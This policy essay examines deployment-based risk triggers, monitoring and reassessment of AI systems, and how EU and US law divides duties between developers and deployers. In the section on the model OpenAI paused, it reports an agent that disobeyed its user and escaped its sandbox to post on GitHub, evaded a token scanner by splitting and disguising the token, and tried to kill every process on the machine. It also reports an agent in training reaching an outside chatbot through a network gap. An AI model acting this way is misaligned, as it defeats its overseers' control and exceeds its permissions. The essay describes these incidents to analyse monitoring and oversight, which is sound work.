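OpenAI could write clearer triggers as it rewrites its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes its safeguards for research, internal use and public release separately, but does not appear to replace the framework.

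One of OpenAI's rules already combines capability with deployment. According to Constantin, OpenAI requires its new monitoring system for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on any model at least as capable as Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools. The system examines every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to computing costs, so OpenAI has good reason to limit it to the riskiest combinations of model and setting.

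### A trigger with three conditions

A trigger for mistakes by AI agents could join a capability, a permission and a setting. A developer might put something like this in its terms for customers:

If

- the model can give its tools commands that they will carry out (capability),
- the system can act outside its own workspace without a person approving each action first (permission), and
- one wrong action could kill or seriously injure someone, or cut off an essential service to at least 1,000 people, before anyone could reverse it (setting),

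then the customer must not start using the system until it has installed an independent safeguard that blocks the most dangerous actions, tested the system with false sensor readings or similar faults, and had an outside reviewer accept the results.

The capability condition is deliberately easy to meet because less capable models often make more dangerous mistakes, even though more capable models are usually the greater risk with weapons. If the trigger applied only to models that completed at least half of their test tasks, it would exempt a model that failed 70% of them, which would be far too unreliable to run a pump. The trigger can instead impose stricter requirements on highly capable models. For example, if a model is good at hacking, the customer could be required to keep the safeguard off the network so that the model cannot reach it.

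The table applies the trigger to the three deployments from the earlier example, all of which use the same model.

| | Capability | Permission | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting tool | Yes | No, because it cannot send letters | No, for routine letters | Does not apply |
| Companion chatbot | Yes | Yes, because it messages users directly | Open to argument | Unclear |
| Pump agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, because 80,000 people drink the water | Applies |

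The trigger gives sensible results for the drafting tool and the pump agent, although the model had reached no capability threshold before release. It is less clear whether the trigger applies to the companion. The companion's owner could say that a message is not an "action" and that no single message kills anyone. A critic could reply that one bad answer to a suicidal user might contribute to a death. Even if the trigger applied, its requirements would fit poorly, because an automatic device can block a dangerous pump speed much more reliably than a dangerous conversation.

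It would be better to write a separate trigger for the companion. It could require the owner to measure harmful answers to vulnerable users separately, and publish the results, if more than a million people a week use a system for open-ended conversation and nobody checks its answers first. The companion has 50 times that many users, while the other two systems are far from meeting the condition. The figure of a million is somewhat arbitrary, but among a million users resembling ChatGPT's in 2025, about 1,500 would show signs of suicidal planning each week, which is enough to justify the work.

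Using several triggers also avoids putting too many conditions in one. If each of three conditions identified 90% of the dangerous deployments, and their errors were unrelated, a trigger that required all three would catch only about 73%. Each condition should therefore exclude enough harmless deployments to justify the dangerous ones it misses.

Companies would still look for ways around these triggers. The utility could have an operator approve every pump change without reading it to avoid the permission condition. The developer could respond by counting approval only if operators catch at least nine in ten planted errors. The companion app's owner could split it into 60 apps with fewer than a million users each, unless the rule counted all of an owner's similar apps together.

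The developer can check the capability condition before release, but it has to rely on customers for information about the other two, and that information may change. If the company with the drafting tool later lets it send letters without review, the permission condition will apply. The setting condition could also apply if some of those letters tell patients how much medicine to take.

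## Monitoring use and reopening the assessment

A trigger based on a deployment's permissions or setting helps only if someone notices when they change.

### How a deployment drifts

Consider the drafting tool a year after approval. The company has rolled it out to 600 staff instead of 200. They have seen few mistakes and now skim the drafts, so they miss 20% of errors where they used to miss 10%. One department has begun writing letters that tell patients how to take their medicine, which doubles the average harm of an error that gets through. If each person uses the tool as often as before, then

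expected harm now ÷ expected harm at approval = 3 × 2 × 2 = 12

These hypothetical changes all look small, and the model is the same as before. Giving the model a new tool could raise the risk further. For example, if the IT department connected the drafting tool to the full customer database, the model could put many more personal details in the wrong letter.

Slow changes are easy to miss if each review compares the deployment only with the previous review. If a product gains 20% more users every month, no single month stands out, but after 13 months it has more than ten times as many users. Reviewers should therefore compare the current deployment with the record that was originally approved.

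### What prompts a new assessment

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model's critical capabilities before first releasing it outside the company. A later version needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the company believes this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To judge how much a version has changed, staff look at facts about the model, such as its size, its origins and its scores on general benchmarks. Under this rule, a change of setting alone does not require a new assessment, even if a utility connects an unchanged model to its pumps.

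The rule makes sense for capability tests, because repeating a test on the same model would mostly give the same result. The utility's decision requires a new assessment of the deployment, which is different from repeating a capability test.

Monitoring after release partly fills this gap. Google DeepMind says it tries to learn from monitoring and incidents, and may update its risk assessments, safety cases and safeguards as a result. But those updates are part of a process for models that have reached a capability level, so a model below every level has no residual risk assessment to update.

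Google has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which goes further. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, tell companies to update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting its risks. The examples they give include:

- a condition that the company had said would defeat its case has come about;
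- the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, perhaps because it has new tools;
- people use the model differently, or have built it into different systems, to a material degree;
- this model or a similar one has been part of a serious incident or a near miss;
- new evidence suggests that the original assessment was materially wrong.

The company must then repeat the full risk assessment and rewrite the report. If it is deliberately changing the model, it must finish both before releasing the change. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem.

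The Code doesn't define a material change in use. It also requires an update every six months for a company's most capable models, but waives this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed. The waiver doesn't mention use. If the number of people using a model grew tenfold and nothing else changed, the company could skip the regular update unless somebody noticed the increase and judged it material.

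OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states these duties in slightly different words. One of its examples is a case where "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". This is only an example, but read narrowly, it leaves out systems that customers build, such as the pump agent.

Anthropic relies more on a schedule. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. No equivalent rule applies when customers change how they use an existing model. The information in a Risk Report can be up to 30 days old at publication, so a change that just misses one report might go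 unreported for about seven months.

Anthropic does consider deployment in other ways. It counts any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research as risky enough to include in a Risk Report. A designated officer reviews major contracts, and each Risk Report must describe noteworthy changes in the company's safeguards since the previous report.

| | Can a change in use alone prompt an update? | Regular schedule |
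|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Monitoring may lead to one if the model has reached a capability level | Periodic reviews for models that may be able to evade oversight |
| EU Code | Yes, if the change materially undermines the case for accepting the risk | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| OpenAI | Yes, if it materially increases risk | A decision every six months on whether to update |
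| Anthropic | Some internal uses can, but no rule covers customers' uses | Every three to six months |

### Events that should reopen an assessment

A developer could make "material" easier to apply by agreeing with its customers on a short list of events. The Code supports most of the ideas below, but the numbers and categories are examples.

| Event | Measurable condition | What comes from a source |
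|---|---|---|
| New permission | The system can send, pay, delete or control equipment for the first time | The Code's ground for changed affordances |
| More users | Ten times as many as at the last assessment | The Code suggests user access as a trigger for lighter tests |
| New setting | First use in a utility, hospital, court or bank | The Code's ground for changed use |
| Weaker checking | Reviewers miss at least 5 of 20 planted errors | Nothing, as this event is wholly illustrative |
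| Incident | One serious incident or near miss with this model or a similar one | The Code's ground for incidents |
| Time | Six months since the last assessment, whether or not anything has changed | The Code's interval, without its exceptions |

Adding a permission or entering a new sector is a deliberate choice, so the contract can require the customer to tell the developer first. A new permission can then stay off until someone has reviewed it. Staff can become less careful about checking drafts without anyone deciding to, so the customer has to measure how well they are checking.

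Twenty planted errors are enough for a rough test. Staff who still miss 10% of errors on average will miss five or more out of 20 only about 4% of the time, while staff who now miss 30% will do so about 76% of the time. A monthly test that treats five misses as an alarm would give a false alarm about once every two years and would usually detect a decline this serious within two months.

The review should start with a short comparison of the event with the customer's record. A developer with 5,000 business customers might have 100 of these events a month, which would take a reviewer 50 hours at half an hour each. The developer couldn't run a full assessment every time, and most events wouldn't need one. For example, the drafting tool's extra 400 users would matter little if staff still read every letter carefully.

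Several changes can still add up even if none of them is large enough to trigger an alert. In the example above, the number of users tripled, well short of tenfold. A six-month review would give someone a chance to multiply the changes together and see their combined effect.

### What a developer can learn from use

OpenAI treats a one-off capability test as a lower bound on what a frontier model might do in real use. For harmful manipulation, it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

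A developer can analyse conversations without having staff read them, by using software that removes personal details, sorts the conversations by topic and reports only totals. *Who's in Charge?* used this method to study Claude conversations. The method works well for detecting common uses, and could show, for example, that a tenth of a writing tool's traffic now concerns medicine. It works poorly for rare uses because the software may hide small topics to protect privacy. If it hid any topic with fewer than 1,000 conversations, it could easily miss the first utility to connect a model to its pumps.

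Reports from people can reveal some of the rest. The Code suggests feedback forms, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and regular contact with those affected. It also recommends checking public forums and software repositories for signs of how people use a model. Customers can report changes directly, which is probably the only reliable way to learn that a company has stopped reviewing its letters.

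A developer can also turn real use into tests, as OpenAI did by replaying past ChatGPT conversations. Long tasks are harder to test this way because an agent may work for days and take thousands of actions.

### The model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company built tests from an agent's failures. The agent could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some employees monitored access to it, and they soon saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed.

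In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post the results only on Slack, but the contest rules required submitting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together while the program was running.

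OpenAI paused access and took the following steps:

1. It wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks.
3. It built a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user.
4. It replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards.
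5. It restored limited access and continued to monitor the model.

The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions in the replays, and OpenAI judged every one they missed to be of low severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access. It also found that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which is the main requirement for such tests.

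OpenAI doesn't give the number of replays or the share of failures caught, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. Several weeks without a serious failure is limited evidence. If employees had run 1,000 independent sessions in that time, the serious failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three. Some of the severity ratings also seem lenient. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it could on the machine, which did no damage only because it timed out.

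The case is still a strong argument for monitored, limited use before a wide release. The failures appeared while few people had access and OpenAI could pause the model without disrupting any customers.

### OpenAI's practice in November 2026

OpenAI described a similar approach for all its frontier models in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to internal use, and again before it moves to outside customers.

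OpenAI regards the move from research to internal use as a large change in risk, even though no customer has the model yet. The model works in isolation during research, but once employees use it for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before internal use begins, OpenAI runs tests that include replays of past coding work. Before a wider release, it looks again at the alerts from internal use. OpenAI therefore reassesses the model when its setting changes, but this applies to OpenAI's own stages and not to changes that customers make later.

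On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

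OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An agent that acts once every ten seconds can take about 900 actions in two and a half hours, but only three or four in 35 seconds. The faster switch wouldn't have helped much in September if people had still needed two hours to decide to use it. OpenAI has addressed that delay by having the system stop the work automatically when it detects that a research model has reached the internet.

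After release, OpenAI relies more on investigations, in which AI agents and human reviewers look for misbehaviour by the model and for users involved in cyberattacks, biological misuse or copying of the model. These investigations can combine evidence from several accounts.

OpenAI also publishes some of what it finds. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company disclosed six incidents in September and began introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems. Any employee can now propose an incident for publication, and if people disagree, the company's safety advisory group decides.

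### What monitoring cannot see

If a customer keeps no logs and has the developer delete its conversations immediately, nobody can look back to see whether its use has slowly changed. The customer could instead report summary information that wouldn't expose a client's documents, such as the number of users, the permissions in force and the results of its planted-error tests.

The developer sees even less of how a model is used when it runs on someone else's machines. It may find public projects that use its published weights, but a private company has no reason to announce what it has built. The Code allows for this limit by having developers document only what they know about how their model fits into other systems.

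Even complete logs record only the conversation, so they miss harm that happens afterward. A patient may follow bad advice a week later, and someone may lose a job because of a false statement in a letter the tool wrote months earlier. None of the 80,000 people who drink the utility's water has an account with the model's developer, so an illness would first show up in hospital records. To find such harm, the deployer has to follow up on a sample of outcomes, for example by asking clinics whether patients took the right dose.

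Regulators depend on what developers tell them, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds limited visibility into how developers monitor and respond to new evidence of biological risk. It also finds that assessments cover trusted access programmes less consistently than ordinary releases.

### From tighter limits to withdrawal

A developer or deployer that finds a problem can often fix it without withdrawing the model. The drafting tool could lose its permission to send letters. The companion's owner could stop accepting new users or return to an earlier version, and the utility could limit the pump agent to giving advice. If these measures are not enough, under the Code a company should restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and then reassess the risk before proceeding.

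Steps that are easy to reverse need less evidence. A single credible report might justify turning off one permission for a day, since that causes little disruption. Withdrawing a model from thousands of businesses needs stronger evidence, unless the possible harm is catastrophic.

Withdrawing a model also gets harder as people come to depend on it. In the earlier example, the utility had 0.78 serious events a year once its operators stopped checking the model's recommendations, compared with 0.2 before it used the model. Suppose the operators are out of practice, and would cause events at a rate of three a year for the first three months after the model was switched off. That would be 0.75 events in three months, almost as many as in a whole year with the unchecked model. If the operators went back to checking properly, the rate would fall to about 0.12 a year with the model still running.

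If the model itself were faulty, the utility would have to switch it off, but it could first have operators practise on supervised shifts. If the danger were immediate, the utility would have to bring in experienced staff and accept less efficient service.

A developer that withdraws a model from 3,000 companies forces them all to change at once. Many would switch to another model without testing it in their own setting, so the withdrawal would create thousands of unassessed deployments. The developer would also lose revenue, which gives it a reason to delay the withdrawal until it has more evidence. It can reduce these problems by agreeing on a notice period and a fallback with customers in advance. Expanding access gradually as monitoring produces evidence can also help, and the Code lists this as a possible safeguard.

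Even a fast withdrawal may not undo the effects of a model's action. OpenAI quickly closed the contest entry that its long-running model had posted without permission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The method was harmless and apparently useful, but OpenAI could not have taken it back if it had been dangerous.

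## Dividing duties among developers, deployers and regulators

Deciding whether to keep using a model requires facts about the model and its setting, and usually no single organisation has both. The developer of the model behind the pump agent knows how it trained the model and how the model fails in tests, while the utility, which can't see how the model works, knows its pumps, operators and customers.

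Traditional safety engineering depends on seeing a product's design. McDermid and colleagues explain that the developer therefore does much of the analysis, and independent reviewers check it. This works better for an aircraft maker, which knows roughly how airlines will fly its planes, than for the developer of a general-purpose model.

### What each side has to tell the other

Each side could fill most of the gap by passing on a short list of facts.

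| From developer to deployer | From deployer to developer |
|---|---|
| Known limitations and ways the model fails | What the system does and whom it could harm |
| Which tests the developer ran, and with what tools | Which tools and permissions the system has |
| Uses it has not assessed or does not allow | Who checks the output, and how many planted errors they miss |
| Planned updates and withdrawal dates | Any change in these facts |
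| Serious incidents at other customers | Incidents and near misses |

The documents developers must provide cover only part of this. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must tell companies that build on it the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy and technical requirements, along with some facts about its training data. The utility would learn little from these documents about what the model does when a pressure sensor sticks.

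The information may also have to pass through several companies. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes products in which one company's system contains another's model, as Microsoft's Copilot contains OpenAI's. The company that provides the product may not have full information about the model. A customer that rents a model through a cloud service may have no contract with the developer. An agent can also call a search engine, and the search company may not know that a high-risk system is using its results.

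Schnurr also warns that suppliers may refuse to serve fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good, if they find their duties uncertain or excessive. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the project, but the conclusions are Schnurr's own.

### The EU's two tracks

According to the European Parliament's summary, *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities. The two sets of rules place duties on different companies.

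| | High-risk uses | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Hiring, credit scoring, safety components in the water supply | The most advanced models from large developers |
| Who has most of the duties | The system's provider, which puts it on the market or into service under its own name | The model's developer |
| Main duties | Manage risks, document the system, make human oversight possible | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
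| What the deployer must do | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, keep logs, report serious incidents | Nothing under this track |
| Main supervisor | National authorities, with some exceptions | The European Commission's AI Office |

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. It is much harder to become responsible for the model itself. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses a test of whether a company has modified a model using at least a third of the computing power that went into the original. A utility that adjusted a model using its own pump records would use far less.

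Duties can also go unassigned within a company. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for assigning them.

### Which rules apply now

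In July 2026, the EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendments did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties still follow the original timetable in Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application*.

| Rules | Apply from |
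|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines for developers of those models | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, including infrastructure | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |

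The delay also applies to Article 25, which contains the main duties to share information about high-risk systems. The Act therefore regulates the most advanced models but not yet their use in infrastructure. Companies' frontier safety frameworks have the same imbalance.

### A utility between the two tracks

Suppose the water utility is in the EU and wants to know whether its pump agent will count as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists three conditions from the Commission's draft guidelines, all of which must be met:

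1. The system is intended to be a safety component.
2. It is for managing or operating one of the listed services, such as the water supply.
3. The authorities have designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law.

The pump agent clearly meets the second condition. It may not meet the third, because the authorities might not designate a utility that serves only 80,000 people. An identical agent at a larger utility could still be high-risk. A utility doesn't have to tell its supplier whether it has been designated, but it can ask for a product that meets the high-risk rules.

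The first condition is the hardest to judge. The agent's purpose is to keep the pressure steady at low cost, and the draft guidelines exclude systems that only optimise performance or cost. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classes an AI pressure sensor for a water network as high-risk, but not a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid. The Commission accepts that errors in the forecasts could disrupt the supply, but sees no direct link between the system and that harm. By this reasoning, the utility's sensor could be high-risk while a model that used its readings to recommend pump speeds was not.

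The July amendments may lead to a different answer for the pump agent. They also exclude systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of optimisation, but they include any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A failure of the agent could let dirty water into the pipes, so this wording should cover it. The consultation on the draft guidelines ended before the EU adopted the amendments, and the final guidelines will need to reconcile the draft with them.

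According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk under the draft, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. This stops a company from escaping the rules by having someone approve everything without reading it. But a system outside the rules also stays outside them if its operators stop checking its output, even though the risk may have risen much higher.

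If the agent is high-risk and the utility built it from a general-purpose system, the utility becomes the provider. The company that supplied the original system must then give it technical documentation, tell it about known failures and let it run tests. But the supplier can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the supplier's terms could therefore leave a utility that went ahead anyway to meet all the provider's duties without this help.

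A separate paragraph of Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its model's supplier, and the exemption doesn't mention that paragraph. The July amendments also added fines for breaking either duty. Even so, a town's water utility has little power to negotiate with a large AI company. Standard contract terms would help, and the Act allows the AI Office to write voluntary ones. The Commission also plans guidelines on dividing these responsibilities, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

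If the agent is in use before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A privately owned utility would therefore have a reason to install the agent early and leave its design unchanged, even if a newer design were safer.

The rules for models are unlikely to fill these gaps. They cover only systemic risks, and an outbreak of illness in one town would probably be too small to qualify, though a fault that affected 1,000 utilities using the same model might. The companion app doesn't seem to be on the high-risk list either, so its 50 million users would count mainly under the Act's criteria for a model's reach.

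Regulators also have an information gap. The AI Office supervises many systems in which the same company develops the model and the product, but the amendments leave systems used in infrastructure to national authorities. One regulator would examine the model and another would examine the pump agent, and each would need the other's findings to judge the risk.

### California's veto and the laws that followed

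The same question arose in California in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He added that it would have applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions, while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

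The objection applies well to the pump agent, which could make people ill even if its model cost little to train. It is weaker for the catastrophes SB 1047 mainly addressed, because a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would be dangerous even in a consumer chatbot.

Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state and describe each new model's intended uses. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without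 meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

SB 53 doesn't resolve the objection in Newsom's veto of SB 1047. A developer has to describe intended uses, but its duties don't become stricter if a customer connects the model to a water supply. SB 53 also requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, which probably did more to make it acceptable than the requirement to describe intended uses.

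New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

California regulates some uses through other laws. Since January 2026, companies that run companion chatbots have had to maintain a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The companion app's operator would have a specific duty in California that the EU's two tracks don't impose. Neither that law nor SB 53 would impose an equivalent duty for the pump agent, although the utility would still have to follow ordinary rules on safe drinking water.

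### Could federal law override the states?

In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has opposed each such move since and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law. Congress can override state laws but doesn't appear to have done so for AI as of early December 2026.

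The clearest recent attempt to divide these duties was a draft bill released in June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the bill would suspend state laws related to AI development. SB 53 and RAISE would be the most obviously affected because they regulate developers, while laws about particular uses might survive. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

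Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect differences between the states to continue but think the election could lead to a federal standard.

### Regulating uses or models

People who want to regulate how AI is used argue that this targets actual harm and the people best placed to prevent it. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argues that regulating uses makes those most responsible directly liable. Howard also favours disclosure rules that give users the information they need to use a model properly, and expects wide access to help more people find and counter threats. Existing regulators also know their own fields. A water inspector understands what low pressure can do, and can apply the same safety limit to a language model, a simple program or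 a human operator.

The best argument for regulating models is that some harms are too large, or too hard to catch, for regulators to wait until someone misuses the model. A terrorist, for example, would not apply for a licence to use AI in a weapon. An article in Lawfare argues that oversight must go beyond intervening close to the harm, though it accepts that such intervention can deal with many problems and that many harmful uses are already illegal. It points out that building a block of flats involves more public oversight than building a frontier model. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) also considers how the law could regulate AI as a technology as well as in particular applications.

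Cost is another reason to put some duties on developers. Suppose it costs $50,000 to test how a model responds to false sensor readings, and 1,000 utilities use the model. If each ran the test, they would spend $50 million to learn much the same thing, while the developer could run it once and share the results. But each utility would still have to test its own pressure limits, because those depend on its pipes.

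Regulating uses and regulating advanced models can work together if each duty goes to whoever can carry it out best. For pump control, most of the duties should fall on the utility and its regulator, with the developer required to share what it knows. A law that regulated only advanced models would miss most of this case. For help with biological weapons, most of the duties should fall on the developer, because by the time anyone can see the use it may be too late, so a law that regulated only uses would handle this case badly.

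### Use behind closed doors

Both kinds of law can miss a model that nobody has released. Writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". Two of the year's incidents support this. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were still being tested, and an OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot in September was still in training.

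A developer that uses its own model knows both the model and the setting, which outsiders may know nothing about. The EU AI Act's duties for models generally begin when a developer puts a model on the market. According to the Act's preamble, a model can fall outside them if the company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to provide the state with summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state can keep these summaries confidential, so the public may still learn little.

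Regulators can also question developers after something goes wrong. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. To learn about a risk earlier, regulators would need a rule that makes developers report certain internal events, such as the first time they give a model internet access or let it work on its successor.

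Government use is even harder to oversee. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a developer's staff usually can't read classified conversations. An inspector general, a parliamentary committee or another body with security clearance and independence from the agency has to check how the agency uses the model. They would need technical help, because an expert in surveillance law may not know how often a model misidentifies people.

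### When the deployer is the only one left

A developer that publishes a model's weights may have no contract with the people who use them. The developer might also be in another country or no longer exist. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that open models should not be exempt from regulation.

EU law is somewhat inconsistent about open-source general-purpose models. Their developers don't have to give other companies the usual documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still make a written agreement with the provider of any high-risk system that uses the model. It is hard to see how a developer could do this with thousands of people who downloaded its model anonymously.

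The EU's new ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent divides responsibility more clearly. A company breaks the law if it releases a system intended to make such images. It also breaks the law if it releases a system without adequate safeguards that people could foreseeably and repeatedly use to make them without significant technical changes. A user breaks the law by using any system to make them. If someone has to alter a system substantially to make the images, that person is mainly responsible.

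The same approach could work for the utility. The developer of an open model would be responsible for failures it knew about and did not disclose, while the utility would be responsible for connecting the model to its pumps. If the utility can't get enough information to assess the model, it could buy the agent from a company that has tested the model and accepts liability for it. If no company will do that, the utility should not connect the model to its pumps.
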